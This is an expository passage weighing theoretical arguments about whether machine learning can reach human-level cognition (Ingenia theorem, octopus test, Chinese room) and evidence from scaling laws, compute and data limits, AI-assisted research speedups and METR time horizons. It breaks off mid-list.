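The point about prediction is good. Forecasters can't say whether it will rain on a particular street a month from now, and a brain is probably harder to predict than the weather. But the conclusion also requires that modeling the system that produces human intelligence is the only way to equal it, which seems false for at least some abilities. AlphaGo Zero became better at Go than any person, and its developers wrote down the rules of the game and a procedure for learning without modeling a Go player's brain. The argument works better against brain emulation, but even there, the limits of current mathematics don't show that no future mathematics could describe the system well.

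The philosopher Jerry Fodor raised a different worry, about the amount of computation that thinking requires. When someone learns a new fact, almost anything else she knows might be relevant to it. A program with 1,000 beliefs would have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations of them to check, more than it could ever get through. The frame problem is the difficulty of working out what is relevant without checking everything. Guerzhoy reads Fodor as claiming only that human-level thought may be intractable, because Fodor doesn't claim that people always solve the problem exactly. If people get by with shortcuts that sometimes fail, a program could too.

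Arguments from intractability also call for caution in general because, as *10 quick takes about AGI* points out, results in complexity theory mostly describe how fully general solutions behave as problems grow without limit. Finding the shortest route through a set of cities, known as the travelling salesman problem, is a standard example of a hard problem. Yet in 2006 researchers found the shortest route through 85,900 points from a computer chip design, without having a method that is fast for every possible map.

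### What one pass through a network can compute

Arguments about representation have the best record of producing real theorems. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that a perceptron, a neural network with a single layer, can't compute some very simple functions, such as whether exactly one of two switches is on. Adding a second layer solves this problem.

The nickname "stochastic parrot", which Emily Bender and colleagues gave to language models in 2021, suggests a similar limit. Guerzhoy takes it as a comparison with n-gram models, which predict each word from the few words before it, using counts of short word sequences. An n-gram model can't add numbers of arbitrary length, because some numbers are longer than the sequences it counts. But today's language models aren't n-gram models, so their limits need a separate analysis.

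Almost all large language models are transformers. In each layer of a transformer, every position in the text gathers information from other positions at the same time. The number of layers stays the same however long the text is. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that if the precision of a transformer's arithmetic grows only slowly with the length of the text, it can compute no more in one pass than a class of circuits known as TC⁰, which have a fixed number of layers of simple voting gates.

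One task this probably excludes is working out where each of five cups in a row ends up after a long list of rearrangements. Most theorists believe, though nobody has proved, that TC⁰ circuits can't do this for lists of every length. If they are right, no transformer can do it in one pass either.

A chain of thought removes this limit. The model writes down the order of the cups after the first instruction, reads it back, applies the second instruction, and so on. Each step is easy, and the number of steps can grow with the list. Merrill and Sabharwal later proved that transformers allowed a polynomial number of intermediate steps can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. (If the text has *n* tokens, "polynomial" means at most some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*².) If the number of steps grows only as the logarithm of *n*, the gain is slight.

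Even the limit on a single pass allows very long lists of instructions. The network could combine the instructions in pairs, so that 1,024 become 512, then 256, until one remains after ten rounds. Doubling the list adds one round. If each round took two layers, a network with 60 layers would have room for 30 rounds, enough for about a billion instructions. So if a model of that size fails on a list of 50, the theorem doesn't explain the failure. The problem is one of learnability, since a suitable network exists but training didn't find it.

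### The octopus

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made the most famous argument about what models can learn from text in 2020. In their thought experiment, two people stranded on separate islands message each other through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns the patterns in the messages so well that it can cut the cable and impersonate one of the people. The deception works for small talk. Then the other person reports that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus can't give useful advice because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are.

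Guerzhoy finds two arguments here. One is that a system trained only on text won't learn enough about the world to write accurately about it. Bender and Koller made a prediction that tested this argument. The language model GPT-2 had failed to complete "Three plus five equals" correctly, and they argued that no model that learned only from text could do this. OpenAI published GPT-3 the same year. In the company's tests, when GPT-3 was given some examples to follow, it got essentially all two-digit additions right and about 80% of three-digit ones.

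The prediction was wrong, but the story may still be right about the octopus, which had only two people's conversations to learn from. A language model's training data includes books on bears, accounts of people fighting them off, and instructions for making spears. The story makes it easy to overlook how much the amount and variety of text might matter.

The other argument concerns meaning, which Bender and Koller define as a relation between language and something outside it, such as a speaker's intention. They argue that training on text alone "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning". No test score could refute this, since they would deny that even a system with perfect answers had learned meaning in this sense. They left open that a model could learn meaning from text combined with images, or from computer code combined with its results. Developers now train many of the leading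 models on both kinds of data, so the original argument no longer applies to those models.

### The Ingenia theorem

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claim to have proved that building human-level AI by machine learning is intractable. They accept that cognition is a form of computation, and even that an efficient program for it exists, but they claim that nobody could find that program from data in a realistic amount of time.

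They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data and can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. She draws examples from a distribution D, each consisting of a situation *s* and something that a person might do in it. Situations are strings of up to *n* bits, so *n* measures how complicated they can be. For each situation, B*ₛ* is the set of behaviours that would be human-like, and B is the set of all possible behaviours. Her task, which the paper names AI-by-Learning, is to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, such that

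Pr[A(*s*) ∈ B*ₛ*] ≥ |B*ₛ*| / |B| + ε(*n*).

The left side is the probability that the program does something human-like in a randomly chosen situation. The fraction on the right is the probability of doing so by chance. If ten of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like, that probability is 1%. The last term, ε(*n*), is a small margin, which may shrink as situations get more complicated but no faster than one over some power of *n*. With a margin of 1/*n* and *n* = 100, the program in this example would have to do something human-like 2% of the time. Ingenia doesn't have to succeed every time she tries, as long as her chance of success, δ(*n*), isn't negligible either.

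Van Rooij and colleagues deliberately set this bar very low. They reason that if even this much is intractable, the real task must be harder.

The proof uses another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies examples that pair a string of *n* bits with a single bit, along with a size limit *k* and a promise that one of two things is true. Either some efficient program within the limit predicts the single bit perfectly, or no program within the limit predicts it with a probability above

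1/2 + 1/2^(*n*^(1−δ)),

where δ is now a constant between 0 and 1. The problem is to say which. With *n* = 100 and δ = 0.5, the second case means that no program is right more than about 50.1% of the time. It might seem easy to distinguish perfection from coin-flipping, but Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is NP-hard, so theorists expect that no efficient method can solve every case of it.

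The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose an efficient method for AI-by-Learning exists.
2. Give it the examples from a Perfect-vs-Chance problem, treating the strings as situations and the single bits as behaviours.
3. Test the program it produces on fresh examples. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
4. If a perfect program exists, the method should find one that does clearly better than chance. If none exists, no program within the limit can.
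5. So the test reveals which case is true, and the method has efficiently solved an intractable problem.
6. That is impossible on standard assumptions, so no efficient method for AI-by-Learning exists.

Van Rooij and colleagues call this result the Ingenia theorem. They conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that looks human-like only when people test it carelessly. They add that engineers couldn't get around the theorem by building one ability at a time, because combining them efficiently would also solve the intractable problem.

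Guerzhoy had already made his main objection in 2024, in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*. He points out that D changes its meaning during the proof. At first it is the distribution of human behaviour. But in step 2, the learning method has to work on any distribution the Perfect-vs-Chance problem supplies, as long as an efficient program can generate samples from it. A method that learns human behaviour might not work on those other distributions, and then step 4 fails. If AI-by-Learning instead requires a method that works on all of them, the proof is valid, but it only shows that no method can learn everything, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

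He also shows that nothing in the mathematics depends on the data being about human behaviour. If the proof were sound, it would also show that a program can't learn to classify the photographs in the ImageNet collection, which a neural network learned to do in 2012, or even to tell bright images from dark ones.

A one-line program that answers every question with "I don't know" does much better than chance, which is all the task requires, however complicated the questions get. People could reasonably give this answer to a fair share of questions, whereas a random string of the same length would almost never be a reasonable answer to anything. So for ordinary human conversation, the task that the theorem is meant to prove intractable is trivial. Making a program that is anywhere near human-like is far harder, but the theorem doesn't cover that task.

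One idea for repairing the proof is that people can carry out any algorithm with pen and paper, so human behaviour must include some patterns that nobody can learn from examples. Guerzhoy replies that learning may be much easier if the data include what people write on the paper. If the data leave it out, the problem may become artificial. For example, nobody could learn to predict messages that a person has encrypted with a secret random key, but we learn nothing interesting about intelligence from that. A repaired proof would also need to define human-like behaviour in precise mathematical terms and allow for learning methods whose built-in tendencies happen to suit that behaviour. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that human-level AI is learnable.

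Van Rooij and Guest have not withdrawn the claim. In *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an article for psychologists, they write that the sun will die out before machine learning produces AGI. The article doesn't address Guerzhoy's objection, and they don't seem to have published a direct reply elsewhere. The closest they come to a reply is a point Guerzhoy attributes to van Rooij, that the theorem covers only distributions an efficient program can sample from. That condition doesn't help much, because it still allows data in which every behaviour is gibberish. Unless somebody closes this gap, the theorem should hardly change anyone's estimate of whether machine learning can reach human cognition.

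### A limit that researchers could test

Noam Chomsky and two colleagues made a more testable claim in the *New York Times* in 2023. Linguists of Chomsky's school hold that children are born with a grammar that restricts the languages they can learn. For example, no human language has a rule that depends on counting a fixed number of words. The three argued that language models have no such restriction, so they learn humanly impossible languages as easily as possible ones, and we can learn nothing from them about human language ability.

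Julie Kallini and colleagues tested this in 2024. They altered English text to create a range of impossible languages and trained small models with GPT-2's design from scratch on each. Some versions shuffled the words of every sentence at random. Others used a fixed shuffle that depended on the sentence's length, or reversed part of the sentence. In another, the marker that showed a verb's number came four words after the verb. The models learned ordinary English more efficiently than the impossible versions, although the difference was small for some of the milder changes. Guerzhoy mentions the experiment as an example of researchers testing a concrete prediction of a sceptical theory.

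The results for random shuffling are not very informative, because random order makes text less predictable for any learner. The fixed shuffles are a better test, since a learner that worked out the rule could undo them. The linguist Tim Hunter objected to the comparison involving verbs, in which Kallini and colleagues placed a marker either immediately after the verb or four words after it. Neither rule depends on the grammatical structure of the sentence, so the experiment did not test the difference Chomsky's theory is about, which is between rules that use structure and rules that count words.

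In 2025, Xiulin Yang and colleagues repeated this kind of experiment in several other languages. Their models mostly learned a real language more easily than its altered versions, but the results did not cleanly separate all the real languages from all the impossible ones. Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald, two of Kallini's co-authors, have argued in *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models* that such models are useful evidence about what is learnable but do not replace linguistic theory. Linguists were still debating that article in 2026.

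The claim that models learn possible and impossible human languages with equal ease looks false, but it isn't clear that models prefer possible languages for the same reasons as children. This matters mainly for whether models and people work in the same way. A system that could learn every human language would match people at learning languages even if it could also learn languages that people can't.

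### The Chinese room

In 1980 John Searle argued that running a program can't be enough for understanding, even if the machine's answers are perfect. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The man looks up the shapes of the characters, follows the rules and passes out other characters, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's. He doesn't understand a word of the conversation, yet he is doing everything a computer does when it runs a program.

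The most common reply is that the man is only one part of the system, like a computer's processor, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply say that his brain would then be running a second system, which understands Chinese even though he has no access to what it understands. The two sides disagree about whether the man's own experience reliably shows what the whole system understands.

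The story is also less convincing once its scale is considered. The rulebook couldn't be a list of questions and answers, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ different strings of 20 words. The man would need rules for analysing sentences, keeping track of the conversation and drawing inferences. A language model with 100 billion parameters performs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations for each token it writes. At one operation per second, the man would need more than 6,000 years to produce one token. It is harder to be confident that nothing in the room understands Chinese when imagining a process on that scale than when imagining a man leafing through a book. This doesn't show that the intuition is wrong.

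Even if Searle's argument is correct, it gives no reason to expect a machine to fail at any task. It also doesn't depend on the machine working differently from a person. Searle considered a program that simulates every nerve impulse in a Chinese speaker's brain, and he said that it wouldn't understand Chinese either. If he is right, a machine could match people in both its answers and its methods and still lack understanding.

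### What evolution shows

Proponents of most of these arguments have to explain how human minds arose. Guerzhoy applies this to claims that rest on intractability, which assume that P ≠ NP, meaning roughly that some problems have answers that are easy to check but hard to find. Most computer scientists believe this, but nobody has proved it. Guerzhoy argues that anyone who believes it, and also thinks that human minds are purely physical and that no physical process could tractably produce them, must accept that they arose through an exponentially unlikely accident. Guerzhoy would sooner doubt that P ≠ NP than accept this.

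A less dramatic option is to drop the claim that producing minds is intractable. Intractability describes how the computation required grows as problems get larger without limit, and evolution had to succeed only once, on a problem of one size. It also had enormous resources. About 10³⁰ bacteria are alive at any time, and if each divided once a day for four billion years, there would have been around 10⁴² cell divisions. Most of those had nothing to do with brains, but the number illustrates how evolution could complete a search that is far beyond any company.

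Evolution is more informative about the learner it produced than about the search that produced it. The human genome has about three billion letters and would fit into 800 megabytes. With a working cell to read it, this is enough to build a brain that acquires language and ordinary competence within about 20 years. So at least one physical learner can acquire human cognition from a feasible amount of experience, and the part of its starting design stored in the genome is fairly small. This is a counterexample to any claim that no possible method can learn human behaviour.

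But it doesn't follow that a language model can do the same. A language model learns from records of human behaviour, while evolution kept whatever survived over hundreds of millions of years of animals with nervous systems, and the genome carries the result. A child also acts on the world and sees what happens, while a language model in its first stage of training only reads. Developers have spent several years and a great deal of money trying to make up for these differences with more data and computing power, but none of the arguments here settles whether that can work.

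## Scaling experiments and the inputs they require

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models of many sizes and found that the loss fell along a smooth curve as they added parameters, text and computing power. Researchers call a formula fitted to such a curve a scaling law. Companies use scaling laws to plan training runs that are too expensive to repeat. Many people who expect AI to match human cognition do so because the curves haven't stopped falling.

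### How researchers run the experiment

In a scaling experiment, researchers choose a network design and a body of text, then train many models of different sizes on different amounts of the text. They measure each model's loss and fit a formula to the results. Ideally, they then check the formula's prediction against the loss of a larger model that they left out of the fit.

The best-known experiment is by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who in 2022 trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. Their formula is

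L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The term A/N^α is the extra error from having too few parameters, and B/D^β is the extra error from training on too little text. The exponents α and β set how quickly each term shrinks as N and D grow. E is the error that would remain with an infinitely large network and infinite text, because several words can sensibly follow most sentences. The rest of the loss is the reducible error.

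Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that parameters and text should grow at the same rate, with about 20 tokens per parameter. Kaplan's team had advised growing the parameters much faster than the text, so for about two years developers trained models that were too large for the amount of text used to train them. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) recounts how later researchers traced the disagreement to details, such as whether to count the parameters that turn tokens into numbers. It also reports that Hoffmann's advice holds under a range of changes to the method.

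The fitted numbers survived less well. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points by reading the colours of dots in one of Hoffmann's charts. The published formula didn't fit them. It also implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although the team had trained its own flagship model, Chinchilla, on 20. Its margins of error were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs. Hoffmann's team confirmed that its fitting program had stopped too early. The two sets of values are:

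| Fit | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann's team, 2022 | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2,085.43 | 0.3658 |

### What it costs to halve the error

Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With the corrected values, its loss is 1.817 + 0.082 + 0.075, or about 1.97. Only the parameter term (0.082) and the text term (0.075), which total 0.157, are reducible. Halving the parameter term takes 2^(1/α), or 7.3, times as many parameters, and halving the text term takes 2^(1/β), or 6.7, times as much text. Training compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so halving both terms takes about 49 times the compute. With Hoffmann's original values, it takes 7.7 times the parameters and 11.4 times the text, or 88 times the compute.

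*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the compute used in training has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. At fivefold growth, a 49-fold increase takes 2.4 years and an 88-fold increase takes 2.8. Better training methods shorten these times. But on the corrected fit, each halving of the error takes 49 times as much compute, so reducing the error to a quarter of its original level takes about 2,400 times as much, and reducing it to an eighth takes more than 100,000 times as much.

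A loss of 1.97 is equivalent to guessing among 7.2 equally likely tokens. After the 49-fold increase, the number falls to 6.7, and the lowest the formula allows is 6.2. Whether the improvement is as small as it looks depends on which tokens the model now gets right.

All this assumes that the formula holds far beyond the experiment. Training the largest model in Hoffmann's range on the longest text would take about 5 × 10²² operations, roughly a ten-thousandth of the estimate for Grok 4. A formula that closely fits the experiment may still be inaccurate at that scale. *Skaling* (2026) compares the Chinchilla formula with a revised one. When fitted to an L-shaped selection of training runs from one collection, the Chinchilla formula had errors about four times as large far outside the fitted range as inside it. The revised formula's errors far outside the range were about a sixth as large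 as the Chinchilla formula's. When fitted to the full collection, the two formulas did about equally well on distant points.

Finding a scaling law also takes careful tuning. Developers have to choose settings for training, such as how far to adjust the parameters at each step. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on one of 268 million. When they tried only four or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they found no dependable law. With 64 combinations they found one, and with 256 it predicted the larger model's performance well. A scaling law therefore describes the best performance that careful developers can get at each size, and a badly tuned model can fall well short of it.

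### From lower error to particular abilities

A lower loss is useful only for the abilities that come with it, and it is only loosely connected with any particular ability. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which smaller language models scored no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. They called these abilities emergent. If important abilities arrive like this, researchers can't predict them from a smooth loss curve.

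Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that most of the jumps come from the scoring rule, which can make steady improvement look sudden. If a correct answer is ten tokens long and the test gives credit only when all ten are right, a model that gets each token right half the time will pass about 0.1% of the time. At 80% per token it passes 11% of the time, at 90% it passes 35%, and at 99% it passes 90%.

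Schaeffer's explanation is probably right about many of the cases. But Lourie and colleagues cite later studies in which better metrics removed only part of the irregularity, and earlier work by Lourie in which as few as 39% of tasks scaled reliably. On some tasks, performance fell as models got larger, or fell and then recovered. The explanation is also less useful for forecasting than it sounds. To predict whether a model can write a working program, in which every line must be right, a forecaster has to know in advance how accurate each step will be and how many steps there are.

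Models trained on the same text that reach the same loss seem to have roughly equal abilities, even if their sizes and designs differ. But researchers still have to observe which abilities come with which loss, and this relationship can fail when the training text changes.

Researchers can also predict test scores directly from compute, without first predicting the loss. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used results from about 7,000 versions of publicly available models. For each of six benchmarks, they estimated the score that only 2% of models with a given amount of compute exceed. At 10²⁴ operations, that score was 54% on hard competition mathematics and 42% on a set of graduate-level science questions. They then fitted the curve for each benchmark to older models and checked it against newer ones. On four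 benchmarks, the share of newer models below the curve was within two percentage points of the expected 98%. On mathematics, newer models kept scoring above the curve, because developers had found better ways to train them with the same compute.

That is good evidence that the best attainable scores depend on compute in an orderly way. But the check across time covered only amounts of compute that the older models had already reached, so it tested whether the relation lasts, not whether it extends to larger models. Forecasts from such curves can also be too pessimistic, as in mathematics, where a curve fitted in 2024 would have set the ceiling too low.

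No test score can exceed 100%, so gains must shrink on any test that models come close to mastering, and sceptics sometimes mistake this for a limit of the technology. In an informal note, *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, Shukla (2025) fits an S-shaped curve to scores on MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge test. He calculates that a tenfold increase in compute once added 12 percentage points and will soon add less than one, and concludes that scale alone won't lead to AGI. But a small gain near the top of a test can be a large improvement, since a model that goes from 90% to 95% has halved its mistakes.

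A more basic problem with using the loss to measure progress towards human cognition is that no value of the loss corresponds to human-level cognition. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people are worse at predicting the next token than even fairly small language models. Language models passed people on this measure years ago, when they were still plainly worse at most kinds of thinking.

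The loss is also an average over everything in the text. If one token in 10,000 records a chess move, and a model's loss on those tokens falls by 3, its average loss falls by only 0.0003. The uncertainty in E alone is about 100 times larger, so a model could become excellent at chess without visibly changing the curve. The measurement also uses a model with fixed parameters, so it doesn't test whether the system would learn from a month in a new job. A controlled scaling experiment can show that the measured quantity improves smoothly over the range tested, but not that it includes every human ability.

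### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

The laws above cover only the first stage of training. Developers can also use compute for reinforcement learning or for longer chains of thought. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, it published charts showing that scores in a mathematics competition rose by a roughly constant amount with each doubling of either kind of compute. Outsiders have little other evidence, because scaling laws for reinforcement learning "remain largely unpublished", as Cunningham and colleagues note.

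Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, used such charts in 2025 to argue that this kind of progress would soon become very expensive. He estimated that matching the gain from ten times as much reasoning took about 100 times as much reinforcement learning. Companies could afford such increases because they had started with almost no reinforcement learning. If training a model to predict text takes 100 units of computing and reinforcement learning takes one, multiplying the reinforcement learning by 100 roughly doubles the total, from 101 to 200. Multiplying it by 100 again raises the total to 10,100, about 50 times as much.

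Ord also thought that much of the benefit of reinforcement learning came from teaching models to reason at greater length. Longer reasoning adds to the cost of every question, whereas a company pays for training only once. In *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026) similarly complain that reasoning models have raised the computing cost of a query by orders of magnitude.

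Epoch's researchers replied that the burden shrinks quickly because the price of any fixed level of performance keeps falling. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite Epoch's estimate that this price has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task. A more recent estimate is that it falls by an average factor of 13 a year across tests of reasoning, mathematics and science. At that rate, an answer that costs $1,000 today would cost about 50 cents in three years.

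Epoch's figures and Ord's argument could both be right, because the figures cover abilities that models already have, while the argument is about the cost of getting new ones. Falling prices weaken Ord's case, though, because each new attempt starts from a cheaper base. Even if he is right about the costs, they would limit progress in practice but not make it impossible.

### Whether the inputs can keep growing

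*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report largely drafted by language models and checked by people, counts compute and investment trends among the few forecasting inputs with real predictive value. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, estimates these trends. The amount of computing a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year and spending on hardware about 2.5-fold, so compute has grown nearly fourfold a year. Training methods have become at least three times as efficient each year. Multiplying the three rates gives about 11, which the report rounds down to tenfold annual growth in "effective compute".

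Spending growth is the part that most clearly can't continue. If companies spent $500 billion on AI hardware in one year and that grew 2.5-fold annually, they would be spending about $49 trillion a year five years later, while the whole US economy produces about $30 trillion a year. Chan and colleagues report that AI companies already deploy a larger share of US output than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. Most of the money comes from investors rather than customers, so spending also depends on investors' confidence. If spending stopped growing and only the hardware improved, the 49-fold increase in compute would take almost ten years.

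Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's total AI computing capacity is growing about 3.3-fold a year, while the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown four- or fivefold a year. Developers have achieved this faster growth partly by training for longer and by using a larger share of the chips, but both methods have limits. The largest runs can already take three months or more, and Epoch expects them to stop getting longer by around 2027.

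Electricity may be harder to buy quickly than chips. If the 100,000 processors behind GPT-6 Astra each draw 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, they need 150 megawatts. If compute then grows fivefold each year and chips become 1.4 times as energy-efficient each year, a training run three years later would need nearly seven gigawatts, about as much as seven large nuclear reactors produce. Developers can spread a run over several sites, but somebody still has to build the power supply. Belova and colleagues see local grid failures and heavy water use as signs that the limits are already close, but Genewein's team sees the investment in energy and gigawatt-scale data centres as a reason to think growth could last until the end of the decade.

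In 2024, Epoch estimated that training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations would be feasible by 2030, with power and chip production as the tightest constraints. That is 400 times its estimate of the compute used to train Grok 4. On the corrected Chinchilla fit, an increase of that size would cut the reducible error by about two-thirds.

Text may run short at about the same time. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast by Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch that internet text will grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress beyond 2028. Villalobos and colleagues put the usable stock of public human text at around 300 trillion tokens. On the corrected fit, halving Chinchilla's reducible error twice takes 62 trillion tokens, and a third halving takes more than 400 trillion. Developers can stretch the supply by training on the same text a few times. In experiments, repeated text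 has worked nearly as well as fresh text for about four passes.

The other option is synthetic data, which models produce themselves. A model that learns from its own unfiltered writing gains no new information about the world, and after several rounds its output can become narrow and repetitive. Belova and colleagues describe this problem, known as model collapse, as a typical risk of current methods. They recommend generating examples from formal logic, databases of facts and other sources that a program can check. Developers already do something similar in mathematics and programming. For example, a model might write 100 attempted proofs and a checker might reject 97, leaving three as new and correct training material. It is much less clear what could check a legal strategy or a biological theory, since finding out whether it is right may take years or an expensive experiment.

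Algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much less compute a newer method needs to reach the same result, is an important input and the one researchers measure worst. Cunningham's team gives the example of matching the loss of GPT-2, a 2019 model, which by 2026 took about 700 times less training compute than originally, an improvement of roughly 2.5-fold a year. Other estimates in their survey range from 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold for all stages of training together. The table shows how long halving the reducible error would take at each rate if training compute also grows fivefold a year.

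| Yearly gain in efficiency | Years on the corrected fit | Years on Hoffmann's fit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| 1.5-fold | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| 3-fold | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 10-fold | 1.0 | 1.1 |

These gains may not continue if compute stops growing. Some improvements work only at large scale. The transformer's big advantage over older designs, for instance, becomes small when compute is limited. Researchers have also measured efficiency while compute was growing enormously, so they may have credited better methods with gains that required more chips.

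### AI as a source of research labour

People find better training methods, and AI may increasingly do this work. Chan and colleagues report Anthropic's figures that AI wrote over 80% of the company's approved code in May 2026, and that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", which means completing it with only high-level supervision, rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, which is a reason for caution, and leading a quarter of the work doesn't mean that the research as a whole goes a quarter faster.

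Earlier in the year, staff at Anthropic had reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. The company estimated that doubling progress this way would require roughly ten times as much uplift. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses instead that speeding up the researchers' own work about fivefold would be enough.

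A small difference in assumptions can produce estimates as far apart as these. Suppose a research project's time is split between people's work and waiting for computers, and AI speeds up only the people's work. To double the project's overall pace, AI would have to speed up that work 40-fold if it takes 51% of the time, but only fivefold if it takes 63%. Nobody outside the companies knows the share that precisely.

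In spring 2026 it was also unclear whether progress had sped up at all. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Mythos, suggests that the model's unusually good results may have come from its larger size, in which case the jump might not last. The technology writer Ramez Naam questioned the size of the jump itself. Anthropic had used its own version of a capability index, a single score estimated from many benchmarks, and the results looked less impressive when Naam converted them to the public version. However, he had Claude do the conversion, and at least one of the older scores on his graph doesn't match the public figure. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, judged that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration.

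Later evidence points to a real speedup. METR, an independent AI testing organisation, studied Anthropic between August and October 2026, using internal data, interviews and the scores of unreleased models. According to a summary by Globaia, METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 times or three times would not be surprising. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup. Most of AI's contribution came from assisting researchers, since it could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself.

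Cunningham and colleagues work out what it would take for AI progress to keep accelerating on its own, rather than double in pace once, if staff and compute stayed fixed. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which each doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. They assume that new ideas get harder to find, so researchers must be twice as productive after each doubling to keep up the same rate of improvement. Each point therefore has to raise productivity by about 15%. They roughly estimate that each point has added 9% since coding agents appeared, which raises productivity by only about half over 4.5 points. At that rate, each doubling would take longer than the last, and the acceleration would fade.

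This result is fragile, as they acknowledge. They get the 15% threshold by assuming that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. If it grows tenfold instead, and the rest of the calculation stays the same, the threshold falls to about 7%, which AI has already passed. If efficiency grows only 1.5-fold, the threshold rises to about 42%. They also think the 9% has been increasing.

In a September 2026 paper, Chan and colleagues are more confident that acceleration is coming. The group includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern neural network research, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They consider a scenario in which AI does all AI research. OpenAI can already generate about 10¹³ tokens a day, and a current model uses roughly 500,000 tokens to do a day of a researcher's work. The company could therefore run the equivalent of 20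 million researchers if expert-level systems needed no more computing power than today's. Better methods would then allow more and better artificial researchers, who would find still better methods.

Progress speeds up if *r*, which compares the growth in research labour with the rate at which ideas get harder to find, is above 1. Central estimates of *r* from three areas of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. Using their average values, Chan's team calculates that the first doubling of efficiency would take 4.5 months and each later one 76% as long as the one before. Progress would then be ten times as fast as today after about a year and a half. But the plausible range for *r* extends below 1 in two of the three areas, and the calculation ignores shortages of compute and data.

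The compute shortage may decide whether AI can drive an explosion in its own capabilities, because even a million artificial researchers would have to test their ideas. The limited data available suggest that such an explosion isn't possible if the tests must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, though it may be possible if small tests are enough. Lourie and colleagues used small, thoroughly tuned models to work out where certain layers should go in a transformer, a question that had once taken the field years to settle. But they also found that small errors add up when researchers try to predict a large model's exact loss, so some large tests would probably still be necessary.

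Forecasters disagree about how soon this could happen. In a November update listed in the references of *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects an intelligence explosion in 2027. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* warns that such an explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance, because the evidence depends on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

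Even a real explosion might not extend to all of cognition. AI research is unusually well suited to automation because an agent can change a training program, run it and quickly see whether the result is better. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate the narrow capabilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. Progress in the narrow capabilities could accelerate for years while the broad ones were held back by a lack of data that only slow experience in the world can provide. In their equations, the condition for accelerating progress in algorithms does not depend on the broad capabilities.

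## Capability measured over time, and what extrapolation shows

No value of a model's loss corresponds to human-level ability, so researchers need another unit to compare AI systems with people over time. METR, the testing organisation that studied Anthropic in autumn 2026, measures each task by how long it takes a skilled person. Its chart of the results is probably the most famous in AI, and many forecasts of human-level AI extend its trend line.

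### Tasks measured in human hours

The measure comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

1. METR collects self-contained tasks that a program can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.
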